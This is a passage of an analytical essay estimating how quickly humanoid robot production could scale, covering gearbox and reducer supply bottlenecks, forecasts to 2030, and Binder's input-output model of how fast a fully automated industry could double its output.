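The number of operators could be much higher. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab to build 6,000 robots a year, or 12 per worker. At that rate, building ten million humanoids a year would take more than 800,000 workers. Denain and Rivière expect larger factories to be more efficient. Tesla's targets for Fremont, a million robots a year and 12,000 jobs, imply 83 robots per worker. Ten million robots would then take about 120,000 workers, which matches Denain and Rivière's upper estimate. Even 800,000 is small compared with the 13 million Americans who work in manufacturing,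 let alone the Chinese workforce. A shortage of assembly workers is therefore unlikely to hold back production for long, though these figures leave out everyone who makes the parts.

### Why gearboxes could run short

Companies already make most of a robot's parts in enormous numbers. The world produces about 7 billion cameras a year, so a million humanoids would take less than 0.1% of them. Batteries, bearings and wiring are also plentiful. But some specialised parts would run short if production reached the millions. Existing factories make enough servo motors for about 4.5 million humanoids a year, enough planetary roller screws (which turn a motor's rotation into straight-line motion) for 1.5 million, and enough torque sensors for 1.25 million.

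Reducers, the precision gearboxes in a robot's joints, would run out first. Electric motors spin fast but with little force, and a reducer turns that speed into enough force to lift a leg. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers. Planetary reducers, in which small gears circle a central one, carry heavy loads in joints such as the thighs. Cycloidal reducers are common in elbows, and strain wave reducers, which use a thin flexible gear, fit into wrists and fingers.

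Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly output of each type by the number in a fairly simple humanoid:

| Type of reducer | World output a year | Per humanoid | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

The maximum is therefore about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly nine times what the world is likely to make in 2026. The practical limit is lower, because this figure assumes that every reducer in the world goes into humanoids, and other machines, including quadruped robots, need them too. The estimates imply about four planetary reducers per quadruped, so 500,000 quadrupeds would use two million and leave enough for fewer than 170,000 humanoids.

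Dexterous hands would lower the ceiling further. Denain and Rivière write that the current Optimus has about 50 actuators, the units that move a joint, in each hand. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* gives 50 for both hands together. If every hand actuator needed its own strain wave reducer, the present supply would be enough for about 190,000 humanoids a year (12 million / 62) with 50 extra reducers per robot, or about 110,000 with 100 extra. Finger reducers are also much smaller than the others, so existing production lines might not be able to make them.

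If Binder is right in the earlier dispute about robot hands, and simple grippers can do most jobs when well controlled, the same supply of gears will be enough for several times as many robots. Denain and Rivière also lean toward thinking simple grippers are enough, at least for warehouses and light manufacturing. They point out that Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI for robots, has done high-precision tasks with them.

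### How quickly the supply of parts could grow

Denain and Rivière think reducer makers can expand production a great deal. Reducers must be accurate to micrometres, a thousand times coarser than the nanometres of chip-making, and don't require a clean room. Chinese companies are entering the market, accept low profits and work close to the robot makers that buy from them. Even without a demand shock, Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, in line with existing plans. They think a shock could raise it 10- to 30-fold by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

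McKinsey is less confident about two of the parts. Strain wave reducers need special tools and measuring equipment, and customers test new suppliers for a long time before relying on them. McKinsey considers planetary roller screws an even tighter bottleneck, since few companies make them and they have few substitutes. At present output, strain wave reducers look like the most plentiful of the three types, but if McKinsey is right, they could become the scarcest because suppliers would take longer to increase production.

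McKinsey says suppliers haven't expanded already because they won't build a dedicated production line until robot makers promise large orders for several years. Robot makers can't promise that while parts for a typical humanoid cost $30,000 to $150,000. A demand shock would remove this obstacle, because customers would pay for robots at today's prices and could pay for the production lines too. Parts would still need testing, because a reducer that wears out after six months can look perfect when it leaves the factory.

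All these ceilings are rough. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it nearly impossible to estimate demand for robot parts, because robots have no standard list of components and the data on supply chains are poor. Many robot makers also design their own actuators, so market figures may miss part of the supply. Replacing roller screws with a different mechanism would remove one ceiling. The figures are more useful for showing which parts deserve attention than for predicting exactly where production would stall.

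### How many robots by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière combine the constraints into a forecast for the end of 2030, again assuming a demand shock at the end of 2027. Companies would spend much of 2028 building factories and expanding the supply of parts, which leaves only about two years of full-speed growth. The table gives yearly production at the pace reached by the end of 2030:

| | Achievable | Plausible or ambitious | Near or beyond the limit |
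|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Building more than 15 million humanoids would require things to go unusually well, and the robots would probably need simple hands. Drone production could increase sooner because it depends less on special factories, and because propellers, the part most likely to run short, are much easier to make than reducers.

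The lowest range for humanoids is cautious. If production reached 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 and kept doubling every nine months, it would reach 3.2 million a year three years later, even without a shock. The middle range requires production to double every six to eight months.

Market analysts, who don't assume a shock, expect far fewer. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts a little over 510,000 humanoids in 2030. Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 from China, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026), and Omdia thinks the world could pass a million a year by the early 2030s. Such forecasts have recently been too low. In June 2026 Fortune cited a Morgan Stanley forecast of about 28,000 Chinese sales for 2026, which China had probably passed by the end of September. But buyers in 2026 include theme parks, and the 2030 forecasts could still be right if robots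 turn out to be poor workers.

Even the middle range would replace only a small part of human labour by 2030. If production grew smoothly to 5 to 10 million humanoids a year, companies would have made roughly 5 to 8 million in total. A robot that never stopped could work about as many hours as four full-time employees. If every robot did so at human speed, they would do the work of 20 to 35 million people. That is between 1% and 2% of physical work, if two billion people do physical jobs. If production kept growing at the same pace for another three years, the share would become very large.

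### Could car factories make a billion robots a year?

A much faster estimate appears in Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?*, a post from January 2025. Todd starts from the weight of what car factories produce. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms. If converted car factories were half as productive by weight, they could make:

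0.5 × 135 billion / 80 ≈ 840 million robots a year.

Todd rounds this to a billion robots a year and thinks converting car factories might take less than five years, as it did when carmakers switched to planes and tanks. Without car factories, production would take 17 years to grow from 10,000 robots a year to a billion if it doubled every year.

Demand on this scale would require very cheap robots. In many industries, costs fall by around 20% each time production doubles. At that rate, ten doublings would reduce the price of a $100,000 humanoid to about $10,000. If the robot worked around the clock for three years, the hardware would cost about 40 cents an hour, and Todd expects the total, including repairs, electricity and AI, to fall below a dollar an hour. The AI is currently the expensive part. Todd assumes that it would start at about $10 an hour, but the best language model in Playground's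 robot tests costs $115 for half an hour of the hardest tasks. If that cost fell threefold a year, as Todd assumes, it would take almost three years to reach his starting figure of $10 an hour.

Reaching a billion robots a year within five years would also require production to grow tenfold every year, more than twice the rate of American synthetic rubber. Weight is a poor guide to what a factory can make, because a press that stamps car doors can't cut gears. A billion humanoids would need six billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times the present output. Carmakers already make or buy huge numbers of motors, bearings and gears, and some of those production lines could probably switch to robot parts. Others would need new machines, so producing the parts would be harder than converting the assembly halls.

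A reader of Todd's post makes the related objection that the factory is rarely the bottleneck. Car plants depend on whole regions of suppliers, who depend on further suppliers, and one missing part can stop the line. A robot also needs much finer assembly than a car, and someone has to calibrate the whole body and run it for a while to find faults. The reader thinks the closest comparison is a chip-making chamber that costs $3 million and is built largely by hand, and that reaching mass production would take 20 years.

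The point about suppliers agrees well with the reducer estimates, but 20 years looks too pessimistic. The reader is picturing a machine with 240 independent movements, while Unitree's G1 has 29 joints and even Optimus, by McKinsey's count, has 78 actuators. AgiBot, the largest humanoid maker, had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Unitree makes tens of thousands of robots a year with mostly manual assembly, so manual assembly alone doesn't prevent large-scale production. Calibration could seriously delay robots that do fine work, such as assembling gearboxes, because they can't tolerate the slight wrist misalignment that a dancing robot can.

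### What robots and AI could speed up

Denain and Rivière mostly leave out the help that robots could give in building more robots, because it would matter only after companies had deployed many capable robots. They expect this help to shorten the timeline after the first few waves of production. They also leave out management by superintelligent AI, which could begin earlier because it needs no robots.

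Replacing assembly workers with robots would not help much at first, because making ten million humanoids a year would take perhaps 120,000 operators, and companies can hire that many people. Robots would save more time on construction sites and in places where trained workers are scarce. The gain would be larger once they could also make reducers, machine tools and the other equipment that goes into a new factory.

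AI could also give factories better plans and instructions, as in AI-directed human labour, and it might design a reducer that is easier to make. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times as fast as anything in history. If so, three years of wartime-style growth would take about 4 to 18 months. Four months seems hard to achieve, because even a fast Chinese factory takes six months to build, unless AI found much faster ways to build factories or used existing ones. A twofold speed-up seems more plausible, because better planning could save months on almost every step, including the long wait between a supplier's first sample and a customer's first large order.

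## How fast could a fully automated industry double?

Robots that can make gear reducers, pour foundations and install machine tools could build more robots without waiting for people. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates that a fully automated industry using American production methods could double its output every 9 to 14 months if it reinvested everything it made. If people consumed part of the output, doubling would take 1.2 to 2.2 years. Both estimates are for an industry that already has the robots and the right mix of factories, which today's economy would need several years to build.

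### What changes when factories can make workers

As long as machines need workers, investors have little reason to build many more factories than they do now. People consume about four fifths of what the economy produces, as Binder notes, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out.

If factories could also build the robots that work in them, far more of their output could go into new capacity. The speed of growth would then depend on how long machines, buildings and robots take to produce new ones of equal value.

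A fully automated industry could keep growing without new ideas by building more of what it already has. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone, so that machines can replicate themselves, would dramatically raise growth. Automating research too would speed up this rise in growth, but automating research alone might not cause it.

### Two quick estimates

In Forethought's essay on the industrial explosion, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that a fully automated industry would initially take about a year to double, based on two rough comparisons.

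One estimate compares the capital that manufacturers own (their machines, buildings and other long-lived assets) with what they produce in a year. The essay inverts this ratio and writes billions of dollars where it means trillions, but the ratio is easy to recalculate from official figures. American manufacturers added $2.68 trillion of value in 2022, according to the Economic Report of the President's table *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025). CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, a copy of government data, puts their fixed assets at $5.46 trillion.

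Manufacturers would therefore need about two years to produce as much value as they own. But if they reinvested continuously, the new factories would start to contribute before the two years were up. Growth would then be 2.68/5.46 ≈ 0.49 a year, and output would double in:

0.69 / 0.49 ≈ 1.4 years.

This estimate could be too slow, because many factories stand idle at night, and more than a third of the assets belong to companies that make chemicals, medicines, food, drink and tobacco, many of which robots could do without. But it could also be too fast. Some of the output has to replace worn-out machines, and the comparison leaves out the mines, railways and power stations that factories depend on.

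The other comparison uses payback time, the time a robot takes to earn what it cost. A robot that earns its cost in a year could pay for a second robot after a year. Binder's figures give a payback time of six weeks, because a $30,000 robot that works around the clock at a job worth $30 an hour does about $263,000 of work a year.

If payback time were the same as doubling time, the number of robots would double more than eight times a year. Yet Binder's full model, which includes the same $30,000 robot, gives a doubling time of about a year. The difference is mostly due to the other things a robot needs to do its work. To weld, for example, a robot needs a welding machine, a building, electricity and steel, and the industry has to produce more of all of these as the number of robots grows.

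Each American worker relies on roughly $210,000 of buildings, machines and infrastructure. If a robot needs the same amount and uses it day and night, the investment per robot rises from $30,000 to $240,000, and the payback time rises from six weeks to roughly eleven months. Payback time also depends on wages. If millions of robots pushed the price of an hour's work down to $3, each robot would take ten times as long to earn back its cost, even though it did the same amount of work per hour.

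### What an input-output table records

Binder uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, to count everything that robots and factories need. For example, the entries for aluminium include the electricity, ore and machining that smelters buy, and those for aircraft include the aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s.

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into tables. This process is so slow that the newest detailed tables cover 2017. Binder uses their data on 398 industries, along with data on the equipment and buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out. Private industry also relies on public roads, water systems and power plants, and including these raises total capital by about a quarter.

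The tables are in dollars, but they track physical quantities fairly closely because a dollar bought a certain amount of steel or electricity in 2017. Binder measures growth in physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP. If machines made almost everything, prices would change so much that GDP would be a poor measure of how many factories or houses the economy had built.

In 1945, Leontief used input-output tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was off by only a couple of percentage points. This suggests that the tables can capture what industries need from one another over five years. It is weaker evidence about an economy that doubles every year, which would change far more than the one Leontief was projecting.

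### The growth equation

Binder's model assumes that everything the economy makes goes to one of three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is a list of each industry's yearly output, and A, D and B are tables of what each industry needs per dollar of output:

- Ax is the goods that industries use up, such as the steel in a car or the electricity in the steel.
- Dx replaces worn-out capital, such as an old delivery truck.
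- gBx is new capital. B gives the stock of machines and buildings that each industry needs, and an economy growing at rate g has to add g times that stock every year.

The full accounts also include household consumption and exports. Binder sets both to zero to find the fastest possible growth.

If g is low, the economy can cover all three uses and have goods left over. As g rises, new capital takes up more of the surplus. At the highest possible g, only one mix of outputs covers all three uses, and nothing is left over. At any higher g, at least one good would run short whatever the mix. This limit is called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it.

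How fast an industry can double depends heavily on its mix of outputs. Suppose an economy makes only machines and steel, and each machine takes half a tonne of steel to make. Machines are the only production capacity, and they never wear out. Making one machine a year uses the capacity of half a machine, and making one tonne of steel a year uses the capacity of a whole machine.

If this economy makes 100 machines and 50 tonnes of steel a year, it uses all the steel. It has 50 machines making machines and 50 making steel, so adding 100 machines a year gives a growth rate of 100/100 = 1. If it made 100 tonnes of steel instead, half would go unused. The economy would need 150 machines to produce the same 100 new ones, and growth would fall to 100/150 ≈ 0.67.

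With 398 industries, a computer has to find the best mix. Rearranging the equation gives:

(I − A − D)⁻¹Bx = (1/g)x

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The best mix is therefore an eigenvector, a list of outputs that the matrix on the left multiplies by a single number without changing their proportions. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about matrices without negative entries, shows that only the largest of these numbers goes with a mix in which every output is positive. The growth rate is 1 divided by that number. The other solutions would require some industries to produce negative amounts.

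### An example with a construction lag

With only one product, the equation is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that producing one unit a year uses up 0.5 units as inputs and 0.1 units as replacements, and requires 0.6 units of capital. Then:

1 = 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.6g

so g = 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67 a year, and output doubles in about a year.

This assumes that new capital starts work immediately. Suppose instead that it takes half a year to become useful. The economy then has to start building now what it will need in half a year, when it will be e^(g/2) times as large. The capital term grows by the same factor:

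1 = 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.6g × e^(g/2)

Because g now appears twice, the equation is easiest to solve by trial and error. g is about 0.52 a year, and the doubling time rises to 16 months. With a two-year lag, growth would fall to 0.34 a year and the doubling time would be about two years.

Lags also reduce the benefit of better machines. If the economy needed only 0.3 units of capital per unit of output, growth without a lag would double from 0.67 to 1.33. With a two-year lag, it would rise only from 0.34 to 0.50. Binder explains in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3: Going Faster* that a lag much shorter than the doubling time hardly matters, but one at least as long as the doubling time largely determines how fast the economy can grow.

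### What Binder finds

The results depend heavily on how many hours a week the factories run, so Binder calculates them for four cases. The table starts with an economy in which labour costs nothing and adds one complication per row. All figures are annual growth rates.

| | Plants run as today | Full capacity in existing shifts | Staffed day and night | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
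| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With construction lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| With consumption | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Even in a wartime emergency, factories staffed day and night would stop for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. The last column assumes no stops, so it is a theoretical maximum. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between these two cases, because robots could change tools and repair machines faster than people do. With lags included, growth would then be between 0.59 and 0.95 a year, or a doubling every 14 to 9 months. If robots ran the factories for no more hours than people do now, doubling would take about 18 months.

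Harder use might also wear machines out sooner. Binder assumes that a machine wears out at the same rate no matter how many hours it runs, which is more accurate for a pipeline than for a cutting tool. If wear rose in proportion to output, growth would be about 2.5 percentage points lower with day-and-night staffing and 9 points lower in the last column. Both reductions are small compared with the difference between the two columns.

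In the fastest-growing economy, construction would rise from 4.7% of output today to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, and primary metals such as steel from 0.6% to 6.7%. Robot manufacturing would take up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%, because robots in this economy are cheap compared with everything else. Binder warns against taking the exact shares literally, since prices would shift as the economy changed, but most of the work would be building factories and making the machines that go into them.

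### How much the cost of robots matters

Binder's central estimate uses a $30,000 robot that does the work of about four full-time employees. If each employee costs $70,000 a year, the robot costs roughly 10 cents for every dollar of physical labour it replaces each year. Computing power adds about 5 cents. At these prices, paying for robots and computing lowers growth only slightly, from 0.85 to 0.79 a year.

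In the model, which Binder revised in May to make robots and computing more realistic, growth would fall to 0.46 per year if robots cost ten times as much and AI needed ten times as much computing power. The doubling time would rise from about 11 months to 18. That is a significant slowdown, although Binder wrote in August that even a tenfold increase would not significantly affect growth. These figures don't include construction delays or more expensive mining.

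In the one-product example, suppose each unit of output used to require human labour worth 0.25 units. If replacing that labour takes 15 cents of capital per dollar, it adds about 0.04 to the 0.6 units of capital, and growth falls only from 0.67 to 0.63. At ten times the cost, it adds 0.375, and growth falls to 0.41.

The tenfold case is quite possible for early robots. According to Binder, humanoids currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, although makers build them in small numbers with a lot of custom engineering. A robot that worked at half a person's speed would effectively cost twice as much, as would one that lasted half as long. Computing is even harder to price because people disagree widely about how much it takes to match a brain. Costs would probably fall as production grew, so expensive robots are more likely to slow the early doublings than the later ones.

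### How long buildings and machines would take

Binder's results assume that capital invested in buildings takes six months on average to become useful, and capital invested in equipment takes one month. For a building, the average delay is about half the construction time, because the foundations sit unused for the whole project and the last materials for only a few days. A six-month average therefore corresponds to about a year of construction. Most factories now take one to two years to build, but Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish large projects in three to six months.

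The next table shows how growth changes with these waits. The figures are for factories staffed day and night and include the cost of robots and computing, but not higher mining and energy costs.

| Average wait for buildings | Growth if equipment is ready at once | Growth if equipment waits three months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 3 months | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 6 months | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 1 year | 0.60 | 0.57 |
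| 2 years | 0.49 | 0.47 |

Output could double in about 18 months even if the average wait were two years, which would mean that every building in the economy took about four years to construct. New chip factories take that long today, but most buildings are much simpler. Construction time alone therefore seems unlikely to keep growth near its present rate.

Binder's third article checks this by giving each industry its own lag. It adds time for plants that are slow to start up, such as chip factories. It also assumes that AI removes all the time spent on permits and that builders match the fastest projects so far. The estimated growth rate is 0.68 a year, compared with 0.63 when all buildings share one lag and all equipment shares another.

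Neither version counts time spent in a queue. If a transformer takes three months to make but the manufacturer has a two-year backlog, the model counts only the three months. Leaving out queues is reasonable for an economy that already has enough transformer factories. It would be a serious mistake in a forecast of the next few years, when queues for lithography machines and memory chips could determine how fast anyone can build.

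### What if people consume some of the output?

An economy that reinvested everything would produce no food, houses or holidays for people. To estimate how much they would give up for faster growth, Binder uses a standard formula that goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey:

chosen growth = (g − ρ) / η

Here g is the von Neumann growth rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to people as they get richer. The last row of Binder's results fits ρ = 0.10 and η = 1.5. For day-and-night staffing, these values give growth of (0.59 − 0.10)/1.5 ≈ 0.33 a year, so output would double in a little over two years. With factories running every hour of the week, it would double in about 1.2 years.

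Economists disagree about η. Binder cites a survey of more than 200 of them, in which the most common answer was 1 and the average was 1.35. The economy would double in about 17 months if η were 1 and in almost three years if η were 2. A discount rate of 10% is high, but Binder thinks people might put less weight on the future if they feared that a war or another catastrophe could destroy it.

In the August article, Binder gives a faster figure, a doubling every 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. If growth is proportional to the share reinvested, this implies a growth rate of about 0.83 a year with full reinvestment, close to the model's results before mining costs and lags are included. By the same calculation, an economy that would grow at 0.59 a year with full reinvestment would double every 28 months if it reinvested half.

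The formula describes a single planner, but robot owners would compete with each other. Suppose two countries start at the same size and could each grow at 0.80 a year by reinvesting everything. If one does so and the other reinvests only half, the first will produce about twice as much as the second after two years. Countries that feared falling behind, or companies that wanted a larger market share, might therefore reinvest more than their citizens or shareholders would otherwise choose.

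Growth also depends on demand. Demand for cars would level off at some point, but most of the growth in Binder's model consists of machines and buildings that make more machines and buildings. This can continue only while the owners expect to eventually want something very large, such as housing for billions of people, an arsenal or a huge number of data centres. If they were content with a comfortable life for everyone, the industry could stop growing long before it reached a physical limit.

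### Other countries give similar results

The United States might have unusually favourable production methods, so Binder repeated the calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. This version uses coarser tables, with 45 industries and data from 2018, and assumes that labour is free and that factories run the same hours as today.

Binder excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom, which came out much faster than the rest, because of problems with their data. Ireland's output, for example, includes profits that multinationals book there for tax reasons, although their factories are elsewhere. The other 16 countries average 0.54 a year, a doubling time of 1.3 years, and range from 0.39 in Germany (1.8 years) to 0.68 in France (1 year).

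Germany can rank last despite its strength in engineering because the model measures how much output an economy gets from each dollar of capital, not how good its machines are. An industry that relies on expensive, long-lasting equipment can be very productive per worker and still take longer to copy itself.

The same method gives 0.54 for the United States, compared with 0.61 from the 398-industry tables. Coarse tables combine industries that need a lot of capital with industries that need little, so the modeled economy can't expand one kind without the other. Binder thinks more detailed tables would raise the other countries' results by a similar amount.

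These results make it unlikely that the estimate of about a year is specific to the United States. But the countries use many of the same technologies and suppliers, so most of the model's errors would apply to all of them. The comparison also leaves out China, which isn't in the OECD but makes far more robots than any of these countries.

### What the model assumes

Binder's most important assumption is full automation, meaning that robots and AI can do every task that production needs, including repairing a pump in a flooded mine and finding out why a new chip factory produces faulty chips. They don't have to replace doctors or singers, because the fastest-growing economy doesn't need their work to build more factories. If machines couldn't do a few of the industrial tasks, growth could slow, but people who had lost their jobs to machines could do some of them.

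The model assumes that factories use the methods of average American plants in 2017, with no improvements apart from the robots and AI. Binder considers this conservative, because companies designed those factories around human workers, who were expensive and needed offices, and robots could use different methods. The model also leaves out the savings that usually come with producing in larger volumes. It assumes that doubling the factories and their inputs exactly doubles output.

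Doubling the number of factories might slightly less than double output if the best sites and richest ores run out. Binder allows for this by assuming that mining and energy need twice as much capital. If they needed much more than that, growth would slow further, especially if oil became scarce before the economy had switched to electricity.

The model also treats the United States as a closed economy that would have to make everything it now imports. In effect, it assumes that American industry could produce Taiwanese chips and Dutch lithography machines with the methods and equipment of similar American industries. That assumption isn't a problem for cement or steel, which the country already makes in large amounts, but it is much less certain to hold for leading-edge chips, whose supply chain includes products that only one company in the world can make.

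The model also lacks separate capital data for each of its 398 industries. The government publishes figures on equipment and buildings for only about 70 groups of industries, so Binder assigns each industry the average of its group. If one vital industry needs far more capital than the rest of its group, the average will hide this. That probably matters little for the economy as a whole, but it makes the model poorly suited to finding a single bottleneck.

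### Why this is not a forecast

Binder's estimate is the fastest growth that any mix of industries could sustain with the production methods and costs it uses. Better methods could raise that limit, so the estimate may be too low if AI invents them. The estimate also assumes full automation, so it could be far too high if robots remain expensive or unreliable.

Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth from AI are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen. This is fair if their predictions are about an economy in which machines can do all industrial work, since in even the more pessimistic versions of the model, the economy grows many times faster than any rich country does today. But an economist who expects automation to spread slowly, or governments to restrict it, could predict ordinary growth for decades without claiming that full automation is impossible.

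A reader who reposted Moorhouse's podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), in which Binder discusses the model, makes a similar point. The reader thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible, but has shown very little about how likely it is. The input-output tables can't settle that question because they contain no information about when a robot will be able to repair the pump, whether its owner will want another factory, or whether the neighbours will allow one.

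## How would today's economy reach that speed, and could it go faster?

An industry that doubled every year would consist largely of building sites, machine shops and metal works, whereas the American economy is mostly homes, shops, offices and hospitals. Even if machines could do every job tomorrow, the country would have only enough machine tools and steel to grow at its present slow rate. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double, then about two more to double again.

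Machinery would have to rise from about 1% of output to 17%. Saving more money would not achieve this by itself, because services such as haircuts and restaurant meals can't be used to build factories. For the first few years, many of the new machines would have to be used to make more machines.

### A small automated sector in a large economy

Binder starts with a simple case. Investors put a fixed share of national output into factories that robots run. These factories use everything they make to build more factories, so they grow at rate g without help, and they also receive new machines from the ordinary economy every year. If K is the capital of the automated sector, Y is national output and s is the share that investors divert, then:

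dK/dt = gK + sY

The first term is the sector's own growth and the second is the outside help. If the sector starts from nothing and the ordinary economy stays the same size, the solution is:

K = (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the ordinary economy. For this it needs capital worth vY, where v is the ratio of capital to yearly output. Setting K equal to vY and solving for t gives the time to the first doubling:

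t = ln(1 + gv/s) / g

In the United States, v is roughly 3. About 13% of output goes into buildings, equipment and housing. That is close to the most investors could divert at first, because most of the rest is consumer goods and services. If g is 0.6 a year, which is near the steady rate for an automated economy that keeps present operating hours, the first doubling takes ln(1 + 0.6 × 3/0.13)/0.6 ≈ 4.5 years.

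The table shows the years to the first doubling for other values:

| Share of output diverted | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 15.0 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 22.7 | 12.5 | 6.8 |

In the middle column, cutting investment by a factor of 130 adds only eight years, because a sector growing at 0.6 a year grows 130-fold in about that time. Binder gets similar results, with about five years at 13% and about twelve at 0.1%. A few determined investors could therefore start an industrial explosion without the rest of the country, though it would take much longer.

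The formula is too favorable to very small sectors. A share of 0.1% is roughly $30 billion a year, about half of what TSMC plans to invest in 2026. A sector that small couldn't build its own chip industry, so it would have to keep buying chips from ordinary companies, which the formula assumes would always have enough to sell.

### Why electricity grows slowest

Binder's fuller model divides the American economy into 71 industries. Each can produce only as much as its existing machines and buildings allow, and a planner decides where new ones go. Consumption and foreign trade stay as they are today.

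The planner's final goal makes little difference. Someone who wanted as many shoes as possible in fifteen years would still begin by building machine tools and steel mills, and switch to shoes near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey saves time by going to the motorway first, even if it is out of the way.

Machinery and metal production double within months. Both industries are small, so expanding them takes only a little of the country's steel and construction work, and they can keep some of the machines they now sell. Electricity is harder to expand because power supply is already large, needs a lot of equipment for each dollar of output, and has little spare capacity to redirect. Doubling an industry that owns 10% of a country's capital requires building ten times as much as doubling one that owns 1%.

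Since every industry uses energy, Binder treats the output of utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size. The table shows how many years it takes to grow if new capital starts work immediately:

| | Twice today's output | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, present operating hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| With the cost of robots and computing | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
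| Same costs, machines running round the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Running machines round the clock saves almost two years, because it raises output without requiring new factories. The cost of robots and computing again matters little. By the third doubling, which takes 1.1 years in the last row, the economy is close to its fastest-growing mix.

### Delays, saving and scrap

New power plants and factories take time to build, and people would want some of the extra output for themselves. These results are for round-the-clock operation:

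| Share of output invested | Average construction lag | Years to first doubling | Further years to second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 50% | half a year | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| 50% | one year | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| 30% | none | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 30% | half a year | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| 30% | one year | 6.7 | more than 3.3 |

Binder considers four to five years the most plausible time for the first doubling. But this assumes that the United States invests a far larger share of its output than it does now. Private investment is about 18% of output. At 20%, the first doubling would take nearly six years even without a construction lag. Investing more than about 70% wouldn't help, since the industries that make machines and buildings can't expand any faster.

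Unlike real companies, the model's planner also knows that demand for power will double, so it starts building at once. A utility might wait for signed contracts, just as gearbox makers wait for large orders from robot companies. But the economy may already have shifted towards data centres, power plants and robots by the time full automation arrives, which would shorten the transition.

Binder expects the boom to make physical goods more expensive at first. Investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, and higher prices would give the owners of idle factories a reason to reopen them. Households could therefore find it harder to afford a new kitchen, even while the country's industry grew faster than ever.

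Scrapping what the economy no longer needs would save a few months at most. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings, machines and other fixed assets, much of it housing, shops, offices and hospitals. Most of it is in use, so the planner can't take it without lowering living standards, and a demolished house yields little that a power plant needs. Postponing purchases of cars and other durable goods would hardly help either, because they make up less than 2% of consumption. Converting car plants could still speed up robot assembly, but it wouldn't provide electricity for the rest of industry.

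The supply of robots doesn't limit growth in the model. Their number passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth, with machines running around the clock. Denain and Rivière's upper estimates of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would lead to a similar total a year later if production kept growing at the same pace. This agreement suggests the model's robot numbers are realistic overall, but the model groups the economy into 71 broad industries, so it can't show whether one part, such as a gearbox, would run short.

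### Faster growth with methods that already exist

The model so far is based on factories continuing to use today's methods. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* estimates that an automated economy could double every four to eight months by choosing different methods, all of which exist now or existed in the past.

The most certain saving comes from removing what only human workers need, such as offices, payroll departments and driver's cabs. If construction were as fast as in the best current projects, this alone would raise the maximum growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year. Better management would add a little more. In a typical manufacturing industry, the best tenth of plants produce at least 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, but only about a third of that gap seems to come from things AI could supply, such as better management and more research.

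Companies could also build equipment that wears out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it will be a billion times larger by the time a 30-year machine wears out, so the machine's output will hardly matter for nearly all of its working life. A cheap machine that lasts five years would be a better investment.

Some of the best production methods for robot labour may be old ones. Since 1947, American industry has saved labour by giving each worker more equipment. But when robot labour costs about 8% of a human wage, a steel mill that needs fifty workers and little machinery can be better than one that needs five workers and much more machinery. For 97 of the 398 industries, Binder therefore lets the model choose among the methods recorded in 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017.

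For goods that are easy to compare across decades, such as tonnes of aluminium, this raises growth to 1.12 a year, or a doubling every seven months, once the human-only costs are gone. Including goods that are harder to compare and the other savings raises growth to between 1.69 and 1.84 a year, or a doubling every four and a half to five months.

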